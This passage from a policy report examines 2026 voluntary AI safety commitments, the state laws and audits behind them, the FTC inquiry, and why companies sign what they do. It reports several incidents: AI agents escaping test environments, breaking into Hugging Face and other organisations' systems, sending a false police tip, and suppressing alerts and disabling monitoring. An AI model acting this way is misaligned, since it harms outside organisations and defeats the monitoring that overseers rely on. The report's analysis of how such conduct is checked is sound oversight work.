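In 2026 AI companies also backed three texts that are much shorter than the EU code of practice and, unlike it, have no law or regulator behind them. In New Delhi in February, they promised to publish figures on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on checking their own safety controls, and in December several helped King Charles launch ten general principles.

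### New Delhi: usage figures and more languages

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names the same developers except Amazon and Cohere.

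The signatories promised that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI. They also promised to get better at testing models in different languages and cultures. India's IT ministry wanted the usage findings to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

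Neither promise has much to do with the disasters the Seoul commitments addressed. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, though, thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all. Testing in more languages can also improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Tagalog.

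Some signatories were already publishing usage figures. Anthropic had reported regularly on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI and academic economists published a large study of ChatGPT conversations that September. The promise mostly required these two companies to continue what they were doing. Figures that show people using a product for serious work also help to sell it. Figures that showed AI replacing workers could be awkward for the companies, but each decides what to count and how to group it.

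There was a similar overlap on languages. At the summit, Sarvam AI launched models for 22 Indian languages and Cohere's research arm launched models for more than 70 languages, while Anthropic was working with three Indian organisations on tests suited to local needs. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, so it had good reason to pay for such tests anyway.

Better tests would still be useful. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft review of existing tests, which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated set of health questions may leave out what Indian patients ask. Microsoft had already helped build a better test with Indian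 community health workers, who know which terms people use and how long an answer they want.

Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to run such tests and companies to publish the results regularly, but the commitment requires neither.

Signatories are supposed to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary survey for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the survey takes three to four hours to complete. None of the survey's seven headings mentions usage figures or languages, though a company could perhaps report them under the heading on human and global interests. No signatory is late yet, because the Geneva summit is still to come.

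### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems smarter than people.

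Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, attended the lunch but was not a party to the accord. The six companies that signed were apparently the only ones at the lunch. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models and had joined the 2023 White House commitments, were not among them.

The accord has four layers. In December the companies and the administration added dates.

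| Layer | What a company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
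| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The text is 308 words long. AI Central points out that it uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for companies that ignore it. The wording is a little firmer than this suggests, because "should" describes what any company with frontier models ought to do, and the six then commit to doing it whether or not governments make it law. But they have not agreed on how to decide whether a company has broken its promise.

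A company can also keep the results to itself, because the internal team and the outside auditor report to the board committee and none of the four layers includes telling the public. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now helps run the non-profit AI Now, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that the accord lacks the 2023 commitments' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The accord adds an external auditor and a board committee, neither of which was in the 2023 package, but gives them less to check against.

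The accord covers only a small part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia trains some models but earns most of its money from chips, and nothing in the four layers concerns who buys those chips or how the buyers use them.

### What the six companies already had

AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers is easier to judge layer by layer.

All six had published a safety framework, so each had at least described some internal controls. The frameworks varied a lot in quality, and in 2025 Nvidia's and xAI's were the weakest.

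The promise about hacking requires more of the companies than a framework does. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which models escaped their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission. The companies' existing controls had failed, so they must build better ones to keep this promise.

There is less evidence of internal teams that check whether a company's safeguards work and get them repaired. The closest things in the 2025 frameworks were Anthropic's dedicated risk executive and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but neither is quite the same.

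Such a team also needs managers who listen to it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before one of the models broke into Hugging Face.

Part of the outside-checking layer repeated promises that four developers had already made. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which includes access for independent evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised limited outside reviews in their own frameworks. An outside auditor would be a bigger change for Meta, which had refused to sign the code.

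The accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator for this job, but an evaluator who tests what a model can do may not test whether the company's controls work, as an auditor would. A company that already pays evaluators may be tempted to change only their title.

OpenAI was closest to having the board layer, since it set up a board safety committee in 2024. Anthropic's board already had to approve some risky decisions. After signing, Meta pointed to work on its board's governance structure, which suggests it still had changes to make. Independence will be harder at Meta than at most companies because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

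AI Central's claim therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic best, but it is not fully true even of them. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and Anthropic was still bringing in independent evaluators. Both may have started this work before the accord, since Amodei had already publicly called for embedded evaluators.

### What they had asked for that month

AI Central also argues that the accord commits its signatories to less than any of them had publicly demanded in September. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had called for slower development and embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive also wanted development to slow down, and the company had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The accord doesn't mention the pace of development. Anthropic later decided on its own to delay a training run.

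But it doesn't seem to be true of Nvidia. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that Huang argued at Dumfries House that month for leaving safe deployment to each company instead of arranging a coordinated pause. The accord more or less takes that approach. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". That is harsher than anything in the accord, but it leaves open who would decide.

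The companies that wanted more were unlikely to get it from this accord, because Trump opposed new AI rules and every signatory had to accept the text. Their signatures therefore don't prove that their earlier demands were insincere. Some critics suspected that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a slowdown to please investors before their companies' share sales, and a weak accord is also consistent with that suspicion. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

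### The case for self-policing and the case against

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His most practical argument was that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it hard to get into them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI or the CIA to catch anyone who used a model for harm. He also thought that the United States must develop AI fast to beat China, and that differing state laws could stifle the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson added that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete.

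The argument about complexity has some merit, because few governments employ many people who can examine a frontier model. But the accord relies on outsiders to assess the companies' controls, so the signatories must think outsiders can do this. Law enforcement is also better suited to dealing with criminals who misuse a model than with companies whose own models escape from tests, the problem that had alarmed people that summer. Johnson's point could equally support a law that lets a regulator update the details.

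The administration has not consistently relied on self-policing either. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House replied that notifying the government of such incidents and putting them right was "not optional". The day after the signing, the FTC had disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

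David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom. He also worried about time, because companies now release new generations of models within weeks. The accord's first deadlines came three months after the signing, long enough for several releases.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, objected more specifically that companies can pressure both the internal teams and the outside evaluators they pay, and that an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. In the week of the AP report, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dispute won't make it easier to recruit outspoken people for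 a team that evaluates safety.

Myers West went furthest, saying that self-regulation had consistently failed. That is too sweeping, since several companies wrote their first safety frameworks after promising to in Seoul. The claim fits the 2023 commitments better, because many companies published little evidence of keeping them.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. The accord leaves the race as it is, but it might slightly increase liability, because someone who sues a company over a runaway model could point to a control the company had promised and never installed. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

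AI Central worries instead about what happens if the accord does become law. The text says it may eventually make sense to codify the measures, and the six companies would then have written the rules themselves. Large developers already have most of the required staff and committees, while smaller rivals and developers of open models would have to pay to set them up. Ferguson has made a similar complaint about the big companies' safety campaign.

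That danger depends on how a legislature writes the law. Exempting small developers would remove much of the problem, and an outside audit too expensive for a start-up might still be worth requiring of a company whose models can break into hospitals' computers. For now, the accord imposes no costs on anyone who didn't sign it.

### The December deadlines

Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding, citing the news site Semafor, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The White House statement quoted by Channel NewsAsia is softer, because companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January and the controls due by then are only "minimum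 internal standards".

The outside auditor's job has also changed slightly. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing models without looking at how the company makes decisions.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little awkward because the auditors may at first have little to measure the companies against. The gap could be useful if companies let the auditors comment on the standards before adopting them. But there is no date for a first audit or report, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

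By early December, companies had said little about their progress. In October OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with outside evaluators, while Google referred to a post in which Pichai wrote that the company tests its models appropriately and was working with others on norms. Meta said it had updated its standards for training, evaluating and releasing its most capable models. Nvidia and Musk's company, which AP calls SpaceXAI, did not answer AP's questions.

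The White House also didn't directly answer when AP asked how it would monitor the companies. The simplest check would be to ask each company in January for the names of its auditor and board committee members. Publishing those names would reveal no secrets, so a refusal would be informative.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and launched ten principles with them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. The foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran the confidential discussions where the contributors settled the text.

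It is doubtful that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that none has formally signed, and that royal sources treat the companies' help with the drafting and their presence at the reception as voluntary support. Freedom Bunker's account seems more accurate, because the foundation describes the companies only as participants. The principles have therefore hardly reached even the first stage of adoption.

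Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives all ten headings, which in shortened form are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Developers should be prudent at the frontier.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those with power over AI have responsibilities and should be accountable.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
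6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI should expand opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI should improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

Outsiders could check very little of this. No company can break the principle that AI is an engine of progress, because it is a claim about AI and requires nothing of companies. Nearly every developer would say it is already prudent, and the headings contain no test that could prove that claim wrong.

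The practical implications under each heading are more useful. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice and education. A patient could check this by asking for an appeal. But hospitals, courts and schools make most of these decisions, while the companies that helped write the principles mostly supply the models, so if there were no appeal, it would be hard to say which of them had failed.

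Under the principles, only humans may decide to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and their approval must be more than a formality. An auditor could check this with records of how long people spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI, but nobody has promised to keep such records or hand them over.

The red lines cover biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. These are the dangers developers could test for most easily, and several already do. However, according to a passage quoted in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), such limits will require international agreement, so the companies have not promised to observe them in the meantime. In Seoul, by contrast, they promised to set their own thresholds without waiting for governments.

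Thesis9 sees some indirect value in the principles, because journalists and campaigners can quote them when a company does the opposite. This would work best for failures that anyone can see, such as a chatbot that manipulates children, and badly for a careless decision inside a laboratory.

Executives at the launch were more specific than the headings about what they wanted. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that safety and security research needs "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If a company promised such an increase and published what it spends on this research each year, outsiders could check whether it kept the promise.

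Russell welcomed the principles but complained that governments offer AI companies tax breaks and data centres while the companies warn that their products could threaten humanity's existence. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. That agreement could give the red lines the international backing they need.

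## How outsiders check whether a commitment is kept

Nobody has promised to check compliance with the Dumfries House principles, and under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. Outsiders have seven main ways to find out whether a company has kept a commitment.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents | What a company has promised, published or dropped | Anything unpublished, and whether the claims are true | Anyone |
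| Asking the company | Practices it never wrote about | Failures it prefers not to mention | Anyone, if the company replies |
| Trying the service | Faults that a customer can run into | Training data, security and unreleased models | Anyone with access |
| Progress reports to an official body | Which companies have fallen behind | False claims, unless the body checks them | The official body, and the public if it publishes them |
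| Testing by a government institute | What a model can do, sometimes before release | How the company makes its decisions | Governments, usually with the company's consent |
| External audit | Whether internal records match the promise | Whatever the auditor may not see | Auditors the company lets in |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that managers hide | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report | Employees, and whoever they tell |

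Most of the evidence on the earlier lists of commitments comes from the first three methods, because outsiders can use them without anyone's permission. These methods can give opposite impressions of the same company. Nvidia scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws when Wang and colleagues searched its documents, but got full marks when Jones sent it test reports.

Progress reports should work better than surveys because every company answers the same questions by a set date. But outsiders learn little if the official body publishes only totals, as the EU AI Pact shows.

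A government institute, unlike a journalist, can test a model before its public release, but the test reveals more about the model than about the company. An institute could find that a model helps with cyberattacks without learning whether anyone at the company had argued against releasing it. Outsiders have to rely on auditors and employees to check promises about what goes on inside a company.

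### What an auditor would need to see: model weights

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. If a company says only that it has an insider-threat programme, outsiders can't tell whether a team watches every large data transfer around the clock or two people read a weekly report.

The law requires companies to reveal little more. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they approach the security of unreleased model weights, but lets them redact what they need to in order to protect their cybersecurity.

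The absence of news about stolen model weights is weak evidence that none have been stolen. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice the theft. Even if it does, SB 53 generally requires it to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

An auditor would therefore need to see at least:

- a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights, including backups and partners' data centres
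- the names of everyone who can reach them, and logs of who did
- past security alarms and what staff did about each
- any exceptions that managers made to the rules, with reasons
- a live test in which someone tries to copy a dummy file out of the network.

The live test is probably the most informative of these because it shows whether an alarm goes off, while the other items depend on what the company chose to record.

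Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require annual audits from 2028. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make the auditor read these materials on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. These precautions are sensible, since security plans on an auditor's laptop would be a target for theft. The Act does not mention live tests, so auditors may need the company's consent to run one.

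Outsiders also need a standard to judge the company against. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by changing the framework, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated the incident. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report carried by the California State Senate, the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model through its developer's programming interface. OpenAI provided the credits for free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

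If an investigator relies on free credits from the company it is investigating, the company can influence how thorough the investigation is. OpenAI's free credits are still understandable, because a non-profit would struggle to find $400,000 for every incident, and OpenAI would otherwise have earned money from an investigation of its own failure.

The choice of model is more worrying, because a model closely related to the one under investigation could overlook the same things, or might even hide them. OpenAI reported in the autumn that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The chosen model may still have been the best available tool for reading a huge amount of material, but METR could reduce the risk by checking samples by hand or with another developer's model.

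Access to the raw logs matters because people describe these incidents differently. OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Both could be right if someone told a model to pass a test and the model broke in somewhere to do it without being told to.

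Anthropic also used METR to analyse incidents with its agents. OpenAI says it has published independent reports since the break-in.

In their 2025 safety frameworks, G42 and Anthropic each promised a review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its framework. Such a review can catch a missed deadline or a test that nobody ran, but it is a different job from investigating an incident.

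### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of what companies promised in Seoul into law. In SB 53, California's legislature justified the law on the grounds that, although the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

The main duties in all three states apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

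| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Annual external audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Its own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
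| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), and the New York date comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). New York's final law left out the audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

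All three laws let the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which matters more than the duty to publish one. For example, a developer would be breaking the law if its framework said it would halt training at a certain threshold and it kept training.

The company can still change the framework without anyone's approval, but it has to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. The laws also give companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The New York State Senate text partly counters this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois require them only to describe how they approach it.

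A company could also write a modest framework to satisfy the law and make grander claims elsewhere. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, though a company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The states will also receive information that no scoring study has had. Large developers must send the states summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless the developer has set another schedule. The public can't see these summaries, but they cover unreleased models, which people who test a company's products can't examine.

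Under SB 53, an incident other than a catastrophe generally has to be reported only if someone dies or is injured. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. Lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, which a California Legislature analysis lists among the changes that weakened the bill.

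They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The main duties cover only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue for a year. The EU can fine a developer 3% of revenue. Penalties for separate violations could add up, but only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

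Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and describe how the audit was done. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have been given real power. This assessment could expose one of the weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found in the 2025 frameworks, most of which included little about who could overrule a decision to release a model.

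The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require it to change auditors after a few years, so Graham Steele's worry about repeat contracts under the accord applies here too. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large gift of credits for an auditor's other research would count.

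The audit also mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. Readers would still know that the developer had done what it said.

### California's rules for auditors

An audit requirement is of little use without competent auditors. California's governor signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's laws. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

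California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, to certify the organisations. Illinois developers could presumably hire auditors from California's list, though Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require them to.

A California State Senate press release describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, so it doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

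According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the proposal would have made the verification organisations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model went beyond minimum compliance. This would have addressed the main limit of the Illinois audits. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it.

### Employees who report a breach

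Employees sometimes know about breaches that no auditor would think to look for. People inside OpenAI disclosed much of what is known about its rushed tests of GPT-4o and the computing power it promised its safety team.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't stop them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the authority to act.

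Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This high standard helps employees a lot because a manager can nearly always find another reason to fire someone. Illinois requires a similar channel and bans retaliation.

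California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection before passing the bill, and staff outside safety roles have to rely on general whistleblower law. The protection doesn't cover going to the press, which is how the story about OpenAI's computing power came out. It also depends on which promise the company broke. A safety researcher is protected when reporting a breach of the company's framework, because that breach violates SB 53, but probably not when reporting that the company has broken its 2023 promise to the White House to label AI-made images.

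### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is investigating the risks that AI companies' technology may pose to consumers. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have been the original reason.

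On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Infobae, citing Axios, reports that they cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them.

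By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

The agency demanded marketing materials, which suggests that it is comparing what the companies told the public with what they did. It could equally be looking for unfair practices, which the same law forbids.

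Including METR could help the FTC, because an investigator's files may show what a company knew and when. It could also make companies more reluctant to give outsiders access. Illinois has partly addressed this problem by exempting auditors' working papers from public records requests, but a federal agency can still ask for them.

### When a broken promise is deception

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarises the FTC's standard for deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so not every broken promise counts as deception under US law. The agency said in July 2026 that the standard applies to AI products, in a proposed policy about companies that secretly steer their models' answers.

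This test would be hard to apply to many voluntary commitments. A company that promised to "work toward" labelling its images has said little that could prove false. A promise to protect model weights may not be material, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. A company that meant its promise when it made it and later openly changed its mind is in a stronger position than one that claims to be doing something it isn't.

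States are already testing this kind of argument against OpenAI under their own consumer laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, claiming that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

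California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to voluntary commitments because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That assurance described what the company was doing at the time, so it is easier to prove false than a promise about the future.

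California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. The case is only weeks old, and California's claims remain allegations.

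Legal powers can work slowly. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but in November the attorney general's office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem because the company had not answered its detailed questions.

SB 53 makes it simpler for California to enforce promises in a safety framework, because the state can seek a penalty for the breach itself without showing that the company misled anyone. No such law covers the 2023 White House commitments or the 2026 accord, so if a company broke one of those, a prosecutor would probably have to argue deception.

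## Why companies choose as they do

Few voluntary commitments carry a legal penalty, yet companies have kept some of them and occasionally done more than they promised. Five explanations could account for what companies sign, what they leave out and what they do afterwards. More than one can apply to the same company.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that companies commit to what they already do. Signing then requires almost no change and earns some goodwill. Each new set of commitments is also easier to adopt, because the sets repeat one another. Anthropic (2025) reported "considerable overlap" between the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it had joined, so its work for one could count towards the next. This would explain why every White House signatory described what its models could do.

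Companies may also avoid burdensome measures because their rivals might skip them. A company's leaders may sincerely want a measure but reject it because a rival without it would save money and release its next model sooner. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by skipping such measures whatever the others do, although all would do better if none skipped them. One would expect companies in this position to accept burdensome measures only if their rivals do too. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all added conditions of this kind to their safety frameworks, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

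Companies may also adopt commitments to prepare for a law or to forestall one. A company that expects a law next year will have to comply anyway, so starting early adds little to the cost. Preparation should therefore lead to lasting changes close to what the law will require. A company that wants to prevent the law only has to persuade politicians that the industry has things under control, and it can stop once they lose interest, so this motive should lead to prominent promises with little follow-up.

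Customers, investors and staff may reward safety too. A bank doesn't want to buy an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems, investors worry about lawsuits, and a researcher with several job offers can pick the employer they trust most. But these people can reward only what they can see, so companies trying to please them should prefer visible measures, and the most careful companies should welcome outside checks that set them apart.

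Lastly, leaders differ in what they believe about risk. The leading American developers face similar laws and compete for many of the same customers and staff, so those pressures can't easily explain why Anthropic and Meta have had such different results in nearly every assessment since 2023. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone will spend more on a safeguard than one who finds the idea silly. Beliefs should matter most where a few people control the company. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. At Anthropic, a single share that the founders control together carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

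### Two rivals and one safety measure

An example with invented numbers shows how these explanations fit together. Two equally strong companies are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure that costs 10. The measure makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 6 to each company because a disaster at one would hurt both. The company that adopts it also gains 2 in reputation.

A company that adopts the measure loses 2 (6 + 2 − 10 = −2) whatever its rival does, so neither company adopts it. The table shows one company's total gain in each case.

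| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | 4 | −2 |
| **Company does not adopt** | 6 | 0 |

If both adopted, each would benefit from its own measure and its rival's, gaining 6 + 6 + 2 − 10 = 4. That is better than nothing, but each would do better still if only its rival adopted.

Now suppose an outside auditor confirms which companies have adopted the measure. Customers have more reason to believe the claim, so the gain in reputation rises from 2 to 5, while the measure's cost and the protection it provides stay the same. Adopting now adds 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies adopt and each gains 7.

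The other explanations change different numbers:

| What changes | Gain from adopting or signing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company already has the measure and only needs to sign | 2 − 0 = 2 | It signs, but nothing becomes safer |
| A law fines companies 3 for not having the measure | 6 + 2 − 10 + 3 = 1 | It adopts |
| The company's leaders think the protection is worth 9 | 9 + 2 − 10 = 1 | It adopts |

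The assumption that a disaster at one company would hurt its rivals is realistic. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the same point about polluting industries, where failed self-regulation often hurts everyone.

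The example overstates the appeal of auditing, though. If an audit costs more than 1, the company again does better by not adopting. The reputation gain may also shrink as more companies earn it. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash point out in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that a programme everyone joins does little to distinguish its members. If the gain fell from 5 to 3 once both companies had adopted, the second would lose 1 by joining, so only one would adopt. But the second company might still join to avoid the embarrassment of being the only one without an audit.

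### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

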